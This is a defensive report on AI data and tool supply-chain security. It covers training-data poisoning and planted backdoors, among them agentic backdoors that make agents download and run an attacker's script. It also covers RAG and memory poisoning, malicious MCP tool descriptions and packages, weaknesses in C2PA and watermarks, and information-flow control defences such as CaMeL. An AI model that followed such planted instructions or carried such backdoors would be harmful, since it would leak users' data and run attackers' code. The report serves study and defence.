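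In other cases the record is accurate, but an attacker has taken over the source. If a company lets its domain name lapse, anyone can buy it, put new content at the old addresses, and get a valid TLS certificate. Better authentication would have stopped the fake click, but it wouldn't expose the domain's new owner, who does control the address.

### Training data

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how cheaply an attacker could change training data by buying expired domains. The paper studied ten image data sets that consisted of web addresses with captions or names. Each user had to download the images again from those addresses, so whoever bought an expired domain could change the images that later users received, while the captions stayed the same.

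In 2022 the researchers looked up every domain on the lists and checked which expired ones were for sale. For $60, an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the data set. Earlier experiments had succeeded with 0.01%, although they assumed that the attacker could also change the captions.

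Carlini and colleagues also described an attack on Wikipedia's downloadable snapshots. The snapshot process copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article just before it is copied. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot keeps the edit. The researchers warned the maintainers of all ten image data sets, and six adopted checks that detect changed images.

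In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that poisoning does not become harder as training sets grow, because an attacker needs a roughly fixed number of documents rather than a fixed percentage of the data. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, and was meant to plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the trigger does.

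The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. However, the backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, and the team didn't test whether it survived *post-training*, the later stages in which developers turn a model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

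Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, a backdoor meant to make an agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. They trained small models on poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands. In one version, the trigger was a company's name in a folder path, which could appear in an ordinary request. In the other, it was a rare string that the attacker had to place in something the agent would read. The table shows how often the finished agent produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts.

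| Model size (parameters) | Folder path | Rare string |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without a trigger, the agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests. A company that ran the usual tests on such a model would probably find nothing wrong.

These results took about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the training text, which is far more than 250. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts. A reliable harmful action therefore seems much harder to plant than gibberish, at least in models this small.

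The most effective documents would be hard for filters to find because they read like ordinary technical writing. They presented it as fact that the trigger calls for the command. With the folder-path trigger, these documents worked in 92.7% of cases in the largest model, compared with 3.2% for documents that imitated conversations with an agent.

### From a comment to a training set

An attacker can get text into training data without owning a website. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a comment on an ordinary page ends up in training data. The estimate comes from simulating the process on saved pages, without posting anything on live sites.

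chance of inclusion = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

The first number is the share of crawled pages that had comments. The second is the share of planted comments that survived conversion to plain text, and the third is the share of the resulting documents that passed the language and quality filters.

At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the data. Most attempts would fail only because the page has no comments, so an attacker who skipped those pages would need only about 6,300 comments. But the estimate leaves out defences that saved pages don't show, such as spam filters. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would be enough. The planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, whereas the poisoned documents in the study by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens.

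Graf and colleagues trained models on poisoned text that favoured one company over a competitor. When this text made up 0.1% of the training data, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model. Post-training on clean data reduced the difference to 2.6 points. It removed more of the effect in larger models, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found in their experiment.

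The type of planted behaviour may explain the disagreement. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on human preferences deactivated a backdoor from an earlier stage. That backdoor concerned harmful requests, and the preference data taught the model how to respond to them. Hu and colleagues used similar preference data, but it was unrelated to their folder names or their command. Clean training may remove a planted behaviour only when the training data covers the same situations.

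### Retrieved documents and stored memory

Many AI systems search a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and add them to the context window. This is called *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. An attacker who can add documents to the collection, perhaps by editing a company wiki, can influence the answers without changing the model.

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a review of attacks on generative AI, reports that an attack called PoisonedRAG succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents per target question. Each planted document has to be similar enough to the question for the search to find it and has to support the attacker's answer. A large collection offers limited protection, because the model reads only the few documents that the search returns.

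Several planted documents can also look like independent confirmation. Suppose a system starts with even odds on a yes-or-no question, and each source is right 80% of the time. Each independent document in favour of "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so five of them raise the odds to 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. If one person wrote all five, they should count as a single document, and the odds should be 4 to 1. Kawada and Kellis's theory predicts that language models discount the second of two agreeing messages somewhat, but by the same proportion whether or not the sources are independent.

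Some agents also have a *memory*, made up of notes they save in one session and read in later ones. If a malicious page gets an agent to save a note, the note can remain after the page is gone. The agent later reads it as one of its own records, and nothing connects it to the attacker unless the program also saved the page's address.

Johann Rehberger demonstrated a memory-poisoning attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in May 2026. According to kayssel's *MCP Security*, the poisoned memory made Copilot leak data automatically in every later session. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work. A company can delete a bad note or document after finding it, but Graf and colleagues warn that a developer may have to retrain a poisoned model from scratch.

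### Tools and software packages

An attacker can hide instructions in a tool's description, which is the kind of attack MindGuard is meant to detect. For the MCPTox benchmark, researchers made malicious versions of 353 real tools from 45 MCP servers and tested them on 20 models. HOL's *MCP Tool Poisoning* reports that the models followed the hidden instructions in 36.5% of cases on average. The benchmark appeared at a conference in early 2026, so it doesn't cover this year's leading models.

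Checking a tool once, before approving it, may not be enough. In August 2026, *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) described an active campaign found by Pillar Security. The attackers promoted an MCP server through pull requests, which are proposed changes to other people's projects on GitHub. The server was presented as a tool for formatting and summarising text. Its instructions changed after three tool calls, directing the agent to look for login keys and cloud credentials, so someone who tried it only once or twice would have seen nothing suspicious.

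In September 2025 the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server in real use. The package, postmark-mcp, let agents send email through the Postmark service and had the same name as Postmark's official project. Its first 15 versions worked properly. The next one, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, added a line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's address.

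The package's name was misleading from the start, but its publisher never changed, so a company that checked who published version 15 would have found the same publisher for version 16. A record of origin doesn't help much when a developer who has behaved well begins to misbehave.

Koi estimates that the package sent the developer between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day from about 300 organisations. This is a guess based on 1,500 downloads a week and the assumption that a fifth of them were in active use. Koi also writes that such tools get past every security control, including email gateways, yet it advises searching email logs for the developer's address. A tool gateway would probably have missed the copying, because the tool added the extra recipient after receiving the agent's call.

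The attack on LiteLLM is a clearer case of a source being taken over. LiteLLM is a library and gateway that lets programs use models from many providers through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to the PyPI registry under the project's real name, so a user who checked the name, the project and the registry would have found all three correct. OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database, reports that the code sent secrets to the attackers.

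LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attack probably began with Trivy, a security scanner that the company ran when it built its software. Customers who used the official Docker image were unaffected, because the image pins its components to specific versions and never fetched the malicious ones.

Integrity360, a security company, reports that researchers discovered the malware because a bug in it crashed their machine. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) says the packages were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, but Integrity360 says researchers found the malware at 11:48 and PyPI blocked downloads at 13:38, about three hours after the first upload. A company checking whether it installed one of these packages should assume the longer period.

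### AI output that returns to the web

The "negative externalities" that NIST mentions in MP-2.2-002 are harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. A company that publishes unlabelled AI output bears little of the harm if another organisation's system later reads it as a human's first-hand account, or if a developer unknowingly trains a model on it.

*Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (2026) notes that generated text in training data makes models trained on it worse, so developers have a reason to filter it out. The paper also reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI now add a watermark, a hidden statistical signal, to text from their models. Much other AI text probably has no watermark, and its style is weak evidence of its source. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (2026) found that classifiers that accurately identify which model wrote a text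 can fail when someone rewrites the text to disguise its source.

Republishing can also make hostile content look more trustworthy. Suppose a company's agent reads a forum post that recommends a malicious software package, and then repeats the recommendation on the company's help page. The next agent to read that page finds the recommendation on a reputable site, with no sign that it came from a stranger on a forum.

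Something similar can happen when developers prepare training data, because some use a model to rewrite web pages first. When Graf and colleagues tested this, the rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two thirds of the planted false claims survived. The surviving claims were in the model's words, so a filter that looks for the attacker's wording would miss them.

### What the "AI Data Security" guidance asks for

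The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA, the FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends ten practices for protecting the data used in AI systems. The first is to use reliable sources and track provenance. The paper advises organisations to log data's path through a system and keep a signed database that allows new records but no changes to old ones. It also recommends signing revisions and using hashes to detect changed files.

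The agencies' advice on web data depends on how it was collected. For lists of addresses, the maintainer should publish a hash of each item, and users should discard any download that doesn't match. Sites that publish snapshots should copy pages in random order or freeze edits until someone has reviewed them. General web crawls have no trusted original to compare with, so the agencies suggest accepting information only if it appears on many sites. They advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it for now.

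Later research has weakened some of this advice:

- **Agreement between sites.** An attacker who posts the same claim in comments on thousands of sites, as in the scenario of Graf and colleagues, could pass this test.
- **Adding clean data.** The agencies suggest outnumbering poisoned examples with clean ones. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents worked just as well on models that had read more than 20 times as much clean text.
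- **Watching for sudden changes.** The agencies treat an abrupt change in a model's performance as a sign of attack and a slow one as ordinary ageing. The backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted had no visible effect on ordinary tests.

The agencies also want data and model suppliers to certify that their products contain no known compromised data, but this would not protect against poisoned data that nobody has found yet. They acknowledge that filtering has limits, calling it "a best-effort endeavor". Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance* describes a separate NSA document that also covers models, software, hardware and outside services.

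### What traffic monitoring misses

In flow records and DNS logs, a poisoned page on a reputable site looks like any other page. A decrypting proxy can read the text, but a false claim in ordinary prose contains no instruction for a detector to find. The table shows what a monitor would have seen in the cases above.

| Case | What the traffic looks like | What could reveal the problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
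| Expired domain | An image download from the listed address | A hash of the original image |
| Planted comment | A crawler's visit to an ordinary page | A record of which text came from commenters |
| Deadbugz | Calls to a tool that somebody approved | A comparison of its current and approved instructions |
| postmark-mcp | An email sent through the usual service | The extra recipient in the email log |
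| LiteLLM | A package download from PyPI | A later connection to the attackers' server |
| Backdoored model | Normal calls to the model | A later download from the attacker's server |

A company that uses a backdoored model never had a chance to inspect the poisoned pages, because the developer's crawler collected them long before. It can still catch some of the consequences. The backdoor in the experiment by Hu and colleagues has to fetch a script from the attacker's server, which a strict allowlist would block. Hu and colleagues also recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, since nobody can guarantee clean training data. Neither measure would help against a model that has learned to prefer one company's products, because its biased answers cause no unusual traffic or commands.

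## Can signatures and content credentials prove where content came from?

A signature can prove that someone with a particular key signed a file and that nobody has changed the signed parts since, but not that the content is true or safe for an AI agent to read. Signed content is also rare. In November 2026, about one news photograph in 185 carried a content credential, and most web text has none.

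### Hashes and signatures

A *hash function* turns a file of any size into a short number, called the file's *hash*. A toy version could add up the alphabet positions of a word's letters and keep the last digit. For "cat", the sum is 3 + 1 + 20 = 24, so the hash is 4. For "car", the hash is 2.

A *digital signature* relies on the same kind of key pair as Web Bot Auth: the author signs with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one. In a method called RSA, both keys work with the same large number, which in this example is only 33. Suppose the private key is 7 and the public key is 3. To sign "cat", the author calculates

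4⁷ mod 33 = 16

where "mod 33" means the remainder after dividing by 33. A reader who receives the word and the signature, 16, calculates

16³ mod 33 = 4

This matches the hash of "cat", so the signature is valid. If someone changes the word to "car", the reader gets a hash of 2 and the check fails.

This toy version is easy to break. The word "cut" also has a hash of 4, so an attacker could swap it in. Anyone who factors 33 into 3 × 11 can also work out the private key. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces numbers of up to 78 digits, so it is extremely hard to find two files with the same hash. Real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long.

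### Inside a content credential

The best-known use of signatures for media is the C2PA standard, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon take part in the coalition. C2PA's *Content Credentials* sets out the parts of a credential. For a picture from an AI image service, the process works roughly like this:

1. The service writes *assertions*, which are statements about the file. One might be that a generative AI tool made it.
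2. The service calculates a hash of the picture and adds it as another assertion, which ties the credential to this picture. It may leave some bytes out of the hash, such as those that store a location.
3. It lists the assertions in a *claim*.
4. It signs the claim with its private key. It can also add a timestamp from an outside service.
5. It includes a *certificate*, in which a certificate authority confirms who owns the key. The assertions, claim and signature together form a *manifest*, which normally travels inside the file.
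6. A verifier later recalculates the hash, checks the signature and looks for the certificate authority on C2PA's *trust list*.

The signer is often the maker of a tool, and the credential may not identify the tool's user. For example, Anthropic's credentials record that Claude helped make a file but contain nothing about the user. An attacker could therefore use an ordinary image editor to put instructions for AI agents in a picture, and the picture could carry a valid signature from the editor's maker.

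| Result of the check | What the verifier learns | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid | Someone with the signer's key signed these statements, and the hashed bytes are unchanged | Whether the statements are true |
| File changed | The bytes differ from the signed ones | Whether a forger changed them or a website resized the picture |
| Certificate expired or not on the trust list | The credential is complete, but the verifier can't confirm the signer | Whether the signer is honest |
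| No credential | Nothing about the origin | Whether the file ever had one |

A failed check is weak evidence of an attack. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news media, checks images on news sites every month. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports that 15 of 6,845 images had a manifest in July. Thirteen were valid, one had an expired certificate, and one no longer matched its hash, which IPTC says typically happens when a delivery network re-encodes an image. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, IPTC four, Adobe three and Canva two, so none had been signed by a camera maker.

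### Why TLS does not prove authorship

C2PA (2025) points out that its certificates are the same type that TLS uses. But a TLS certificate authenticates only the server, not the author of a comment on the page.

TLS protection also ends when the data arrives. During a connection, the browser and the server share the secret keys that protect the page, so either could have produced the protected data. An agent's operator therefore can't use a TLS recording by itself to prove to anyone else that a site sent a particular text. Only the holder of the private key can make a digital signature, so a signed file can still serve as evidence after someone copies it.

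A news site could sign its pages as well as encrypt them, but a signature on a whole page would also cover readers' comments. To tell the article from the comments, an agent would need a separate signature on the article or signatures from the commenters.

### How credentials get lost

Many websites remove credentials when they process a file. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), The Washington Post posted a video from OpenAI's Sora generator to eight platforms, all of which removed its credential. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was altered or synthetic, and viewers had to open the description to see this.

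A larger test suggests that platforms now read credentials more often but still don't keep them. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues made 17 images and videos with ten AI tools and uploaded them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in September 2026. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads as AI-generated. Instagram did best, with 14 of 17, and X worst, with 7 of 17.

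The paper's abstract describes this 61% as the rate for content with standard machine-readable signals, but two of the files, from the tool Luma, had only a visible watermark. Excluding those two files, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads, or 65%. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts, most of the signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still detect. An agent that downloads a picture from one of these platforms will therefore often get a copy without its credential, even if the platform used that credential to label the post.

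A reader can also remove a credential by accident. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that Sora's download button kept the credential, while right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without one. ChatGPT's failure also shows that a chatbot may not recognise content from its own maker's tools. An agent's program has to check the credential and give the model the result, because the model may receive only the picture.

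### Valid signatures on false content

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera in a firmware update on 27 August 2025. The photographer Adam Horshack then found a way to make the camera sign pictures it hadn't taken. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* describes how he put a specially encoded image into a raw file from another camera, then used the Z6 III's multiple-exposure feature to get an image with a genuine signature.

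According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. It also told users that all the certificates it had issued were invalid.

Some checking tools kept accepting the forgeries. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) examined an AI image that Horshack had signed with the camera. They say Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025. After that, Adobe's checker still reported the signature as valid, while another approved tool reported it as invalid. Neither tool showed that the certificate had been revoked.

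The C2PA standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional, to protect privacy. A tool that does check has to ask an online service about the particular certificate, which can reveal what the user is looking at. The standard forbids tools from downloading a list of all revoked certificates instead. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that such lists protect privacy better, which seems right, because downloading the whole list doesn't reveal which certificate the user is checking.

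In other tests, they found more ways to mislead a verifier. They changed the location stored in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro without breaking its signature, because the camera left the location out of the hash. They also replaced timestamps without detection. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

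The researchers conclude that nobody should rely on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. The blogger Goedecke describes one of them, Neal Krawetz, as a leading opponent of the standard, but the researchers' examples are concrete and others can check them. C2PA adopted some of the group's suggestions in version 2.3 (January 2026). According to Golaszewski and colleagues, version 2.4 (April) addressed none of their remaining concerns.

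Accounts also differ on how well C2PA checks the products that use its standard. Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up* reports that since 2026 only products that have passed C2PA's conformance program can produce signatures that validate as trusted, and calls the requirements stringent. Golaszewski and colleagues say that approval rests largely on what companies report about themselves, with no examination of the product or its source code. Strict rules for handling keys are useful, but finding a flaw like Nikon's requires testing the camera.

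Even software that works correctly will sign false input. If an attacker feeds a fake video stream into a device, the software signs it like any other recording. *Signing Right Away* (2025) calls this "garbage in, gospel out". An attacker can also replace a file's manifest with one that contains different statements, which *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) calls a re-signing attack. The new signature may pass every check, because the file matches what the new signer signed.

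The same applies to text. If a reputable company signs a help page that repeats a malicious instruction from a forum, the signature correctly identifies the company, but the instruction is still malicious. An agent that treats signed text as safe would be easier to attack than one that treats all web text with suspicion.

### Watermarks

A watermark is hidden in the content itself, so it can survive some changes that remove a credential, but it holds less information. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) suggests using a watermark to link a copied picture to a fuller record stored elsewhere. If the watermark and a signed history disagree, a reviewer has a good reason to investigate. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) reports that OpenAI combines C2PA credentials with Google's SynthID watermark.

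Text watermarks depend on word choice. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. A language model often has several good candidates for the next word and picks one at random. With a watermark, a secret key and the previous few words determine which one it picks. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can test whether the words fit the resulting pattern.

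Watermark detection works much better on long passages. As a simplified, invented example, suppose the key gives each word choice a score of 0 or 1, and the scores average 0.5 in ordinary text and 0.6 in watermarked text. In a passage with 25 choices, ordinary text would reach 0.6 by luck about one time in five. With 400 choices, that would happen less than once in 20,000 passages.

Factual statements and computer code leave few choices of wording, so they carry a weaker watermark. Anthropic says light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely, but replacing every word will. The test can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and it can't detect another company's watermark. Anthropic gives no detection or false positive rates.

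There is little public evidence on image watermarks either. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, removed the visible marks from five images made with Google's Nano Banana Pro, and Gemini still identified all five as AI-generated. With only five images, the true detection rate could be as low as about 48%.

*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) notes that keeping a watermarking method private makes it more secure but makes public checks harder. An attacker who can query a public detector can keep editing a file until the watermark disappears, while a company without access to a detector can't check what its agents read.

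A watermark may show that an AI system helped to write a page, but not who asked for the text or what sources the system used. Blocking watermarked text would be a poor defence against prompt injection, because a person can write a planted instruction without AI, and a harmless AI-written summary can carry a strong watermark.

### The EU's duty to mark AI output

The EU's AI Act now requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form. The duty, in Article 50(2), covers text, images, audio and video. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) sets out two starting dates:

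- For systems that reached the market on or after 2 August 2026, the duty has applied since 2 August.
- For older systems, it has applied since 2 December 2026.

The later date comes from the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. For marking, the Omnibus gave four more months only to older systems, though some news coverage described it as a general delay to the AI Act. The later deadline passed too recently for anyone to have measured compliance properly.

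A voluntary code of practice describes how companies can meet the duty. Anthropic says about 190 organisations have signed it. In August, the company said it would watermark text from new Claude models worldwide, because it had no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. It was also preparing a detection service for outside programs.

The duty should increase the amount of marked AI text, but it won't identify who wrote most web pages. It doesn't require people to sign what they write, and an attacker can run a model that adds no mark. Article 50 separately requires anyone who uses AI to make deepfakes to disclose this visibly, except for purely personal use.

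The AI Act's marking duty also doesn't apply to the platforms that remove the marks. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to reduce certain risks to society, and it lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure, but Rijsbosch and colleagues note that this measure isn't compulsory. More AI output may therefore be marked when it is generated without many more agents receiving content that still has its mark.

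### Signing software, models and datasets

Software has better-developed signing systems than web text. *Sigstore*, an open-source project, lets developers sign packages without keeping a permanent private key. A developer or an automated build system logs in through an existing account and receives a certificate that lasts only a few minutes. Sigstore's software then signs the package, and a public log records the signature, so a project can search the log for signatures made in its name that it didn't make.

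A signature on a package identifies the signer but not the source code behind it. *SLSA* (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of requirements for recording how a package was built. The signed record identifies the source code and the system that built the package from it. At the stricter levels, the build system has to keep its signing key away from the build steps, so that malicious code in those steps can't forge the record.

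Developers can list MCP servers in an official registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025. The registry checks that a publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name. It stores descriptions of servers and links to them, but not their code.

The table applies these checks to the LiteLLM and postmark-mcp attacks from the previous section. The results are inferred from how each check works, because nobody tested the checks during the attacks.

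| Check | LiteLLM | postmark-mcp |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved version and hash | Blocks the malicious versions until someone approves them | Blocks the 16th version until someone approves it |
| Sigstore signature | Fails if the attackers had only stolen an upload password; passes if they could log in as the project | Passes, because the publisher was the same |
| SLSA build record | Missing if the attackers built the package elsewhere; may pass if they controlled the build | Passes, but points to the publisher's source code and not Postmark's |
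| MCP registry name check | Doesn't apply to a PyPI package | Prevents a name under Postmark's domain, but not one under the publisher's own |

Approving a specific version works in both cases because the malicious code arrived in an update. It would also delay security fixes, and someone still has to read the new code before approving it. The other checks help only if the installer rejects packages that fail them or have no signature.

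None of the package checks would have caught Deadbugz, the tool server whose instructions changed after three calls, because a package's signature doesn't cover what a remote server sends later. An agent program could save a hash of the approved instructions and compare it with the hash of each new version, which would expose the change before the model reads the new text.

The OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, has published a method for signing AI models. Large models consist of many files, so the signing software hashes each file and signs the list of hashes. A user can then detect a replaced or missing file. Dataset publishers can likewise sign a list of the image hashes described in the previous section.

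These methods protect a model or dataset only after its publisher has signed it. If a developer unknowingly trains on poisoned pages and then signs the finished model, the signature covers the backdoor too. Likewise, if a dataset already contains poisoned documents when its publisher makes the list of hashes, the list includes those documents.

### How much content carries a credential?

The November scan in IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) covered 7,350 images on 477 news sites. Only about 40 of them (0.54%) had a C2PA credential. The share in July was 0.22%, but the November scan included more publishers, so the increase may partly reflect a different selection of sites.

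Even the November figure may be too high for news images in general. IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) explains that the scan takes only the main image from each of up to 20 recent articles per site. Those images are the most likely to keep their metadata. But some publishers serve crawlers different copies from the ones people see.

No comparable survey of web text seems to exist. Agents read mostly text, and the comments, forum posts and emails in which attackers plant instructions normally carry no C2PA credential. Many emails carry a signature from the sender's mail domain, but an attacker can send a correctly signed email from their own domain. An agent program that converts a page to plain text would also discard any credential stored in the page's images or metadata.

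### Does partial coverage help?

Supporters of C2PA argue that a credential is useful even if most files lack one. IPTC reports that Ukraine's public broadcaster signs its journalism and that a Japanese broadcaster has used C2PA in production for a year. IPTC also keeps a list of certificates for verified news publishers, so readers can check that a signature comes from the real organisation. Critics reply that readers can infer almost nothing from a missing credential.

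Both claims can be true, as a short calculation shows. Suppose someone wants to know whether a photograph really came from a certain publisher. Let c be the share of the publisher's genuine photographs that arrive with a valid credential, and f the share of forgeries that do. The check changes the odds that the photograph is genuine as follows:

credential present: new odds = old odds × c / f

credential absent: new odds = old odds × (1 − c) / (1 − f)

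If 0.54% of genuine items and one forgery in 100,000 have a valid credential, finding a credential multiplies the odds that an item is genuine by 540, while finding none barely changes them (a factor of about 0.995).

If the publisher signs everything and 95% of its photographs arrive with the credential intact, a missing credential divides the odds that a photograph came from that publisher by about 20. The share of a source's files that arrive signed therefore matters more than the share of the whole web that is signed. A company whose agents rely on a few data suppliers could require all of them to sign their files and reject anything unsigned, but the same rule would reject almost everything on the open web.

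The calculation depends heavily on f. A flaw like Nikon's can suddenly raise f by letting many forgeries pass, and a tool that doesn't check whether certificates have been revoked will keep accepting those forgeries after the manufacturer has fixed the problem. Stripping credentials lowers c, because a photograph that its publisher signed may reach the reader unsigned.

People may also read too much into a label. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues found that provenance labels made people trust digital news platforms more (*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*), which helps only when the labelled content deserves that trust. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research in which labelling some AI content made people more likely to believe misleading AI content that had no label. An agent's operator can avoid both mistakes by using a credential only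 to establish who signed a file, and deciding separately what the agent may do with it.

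## Can an AI system keep track of origin while it works?

An AI system can keep track of origin while it works, but the program around the model has to do it, because models can't reliably identify who wrote a passage. The program labels everything the model reads and checks the labels before each action. It can then stop an agent from sending private data to a stranger even after a planted instruction has misled the model. The main drawback is that agents become less useful. In outside tests of CaMeL, one of the two designs described below, agents completed only about 30% to 40% of ordinary tasks.

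### How labels combine

*Information-flow control* means tracking data through a system and restricting where it can go. The idea is much older than language models. *SPA* (2026) traces its secrecy rules to the Bell–LaPadula security model and its trust rules to the Biba model. Each piece of data carries an *origin label*, which records whether its source is trusted, and a *secrecy label*, which lists who may read it.

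Anything made from several inputs gets the strictest combination of their labels:

origin = untrusted, if any input is untrusted

readers = readers of input 1 ∩ readers of input 2 ∩ …

The symbol ∩ means only the people who are on every list. A model's output gets the combined label of its whole context window, because it's hard to tell which passages influenced the output.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Priya has emailed Alex a preview of the quarterly sales. Marco, who isn't allowed to see the numbers yet, has emailed Alex to ask about them. Once Alex's agent has read both emails, only people permitted to read both may read what it writes, which leaves {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. The agent must therefore ask Alex before answering Marco.

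The program also needs policies that set which labels each action accepts. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two basic ones. An action with serious consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if everything that led to it is trusted. Data may go only to people who are allowed to read it. For tools that send data out, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) requires only one of these conditions. An agent that has read nothing untrusted may send private data out, since its user presumably wanted that.

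### A summary with the calendar open

Suppose Anna asks her agent to summarise a web page while the agent also has her private calendar open. The page contains a hidden instruction to put her appointments into a web address on an attacker's server. The table shows how the "either condition" policy applies to this run.

| Step | Label of the new data | Context afterwards | Result of the check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
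| Anna makes her request | Trusted, public | Trusted, public | None needed |
| The agent reads the calendar | Trusted, Anna only | Trusted, Anna only | Allowed, because nothing leaves |
| The agent fetches the page | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, Anna only | Allowed, because the context is still trusted when the request leaves |
| The agent requests the attacker's address | None | Unchanged | Blocked, because the context is untrusted and the attacker isn't a permitted reader |
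| The agent shows Anna the summary | Untrusted, Anna only | Unchanged | Allowed, because Anna may read everything in it |

The program does not have to recognise the instruction as an attack. For the same reason, it would also block a harmless request at that point, such as following a link to a second news article. If the agent had not opened the calendar, it could have followed the link, because the context would have contained nothing private.

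Showing Anna the summary is safe only if the software displaying it doesn't send data elsewhere. In EchoLeak, the browser leaked data by loading an image in the answer. Microsoft suggests treating links to outside hosts as public channels, so that the same check covers them.

### CaMeL writes the plan before it reads the data

In 2023 Willison proposed splitting an agent between two models. A *privileged* model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, while a *quarantined* model reads that text but has no tools. Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere built on this idea in CaMeL, released in 2025. They also pointed out that in Willison's design, an attacker who can't choose the agent's actions may still change the data those actions use, such as the address a document is sent to.

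Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder:

1. The privileged model reads the request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that gets the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. A special interpreter runs the program and stores the email in a variable, which the privileged model never sees.
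3. The quarantined model extracts the address. The interpreter records that the address came from the email.
4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the address against the policy. If the user hasn't already approved that address, the system can ask.

An instruction in the email can change the address in step 3, but it can't add a step that deletes files. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property *control-flow integrity*. The agent's plan can depend only on the user's request and other trusted information, though untrusted data can still determine which branch of the plan the agent takes. The plan alone also doesn't stop the reminder from going to a false address, so an operator who sets no policies gets only part of the protection.

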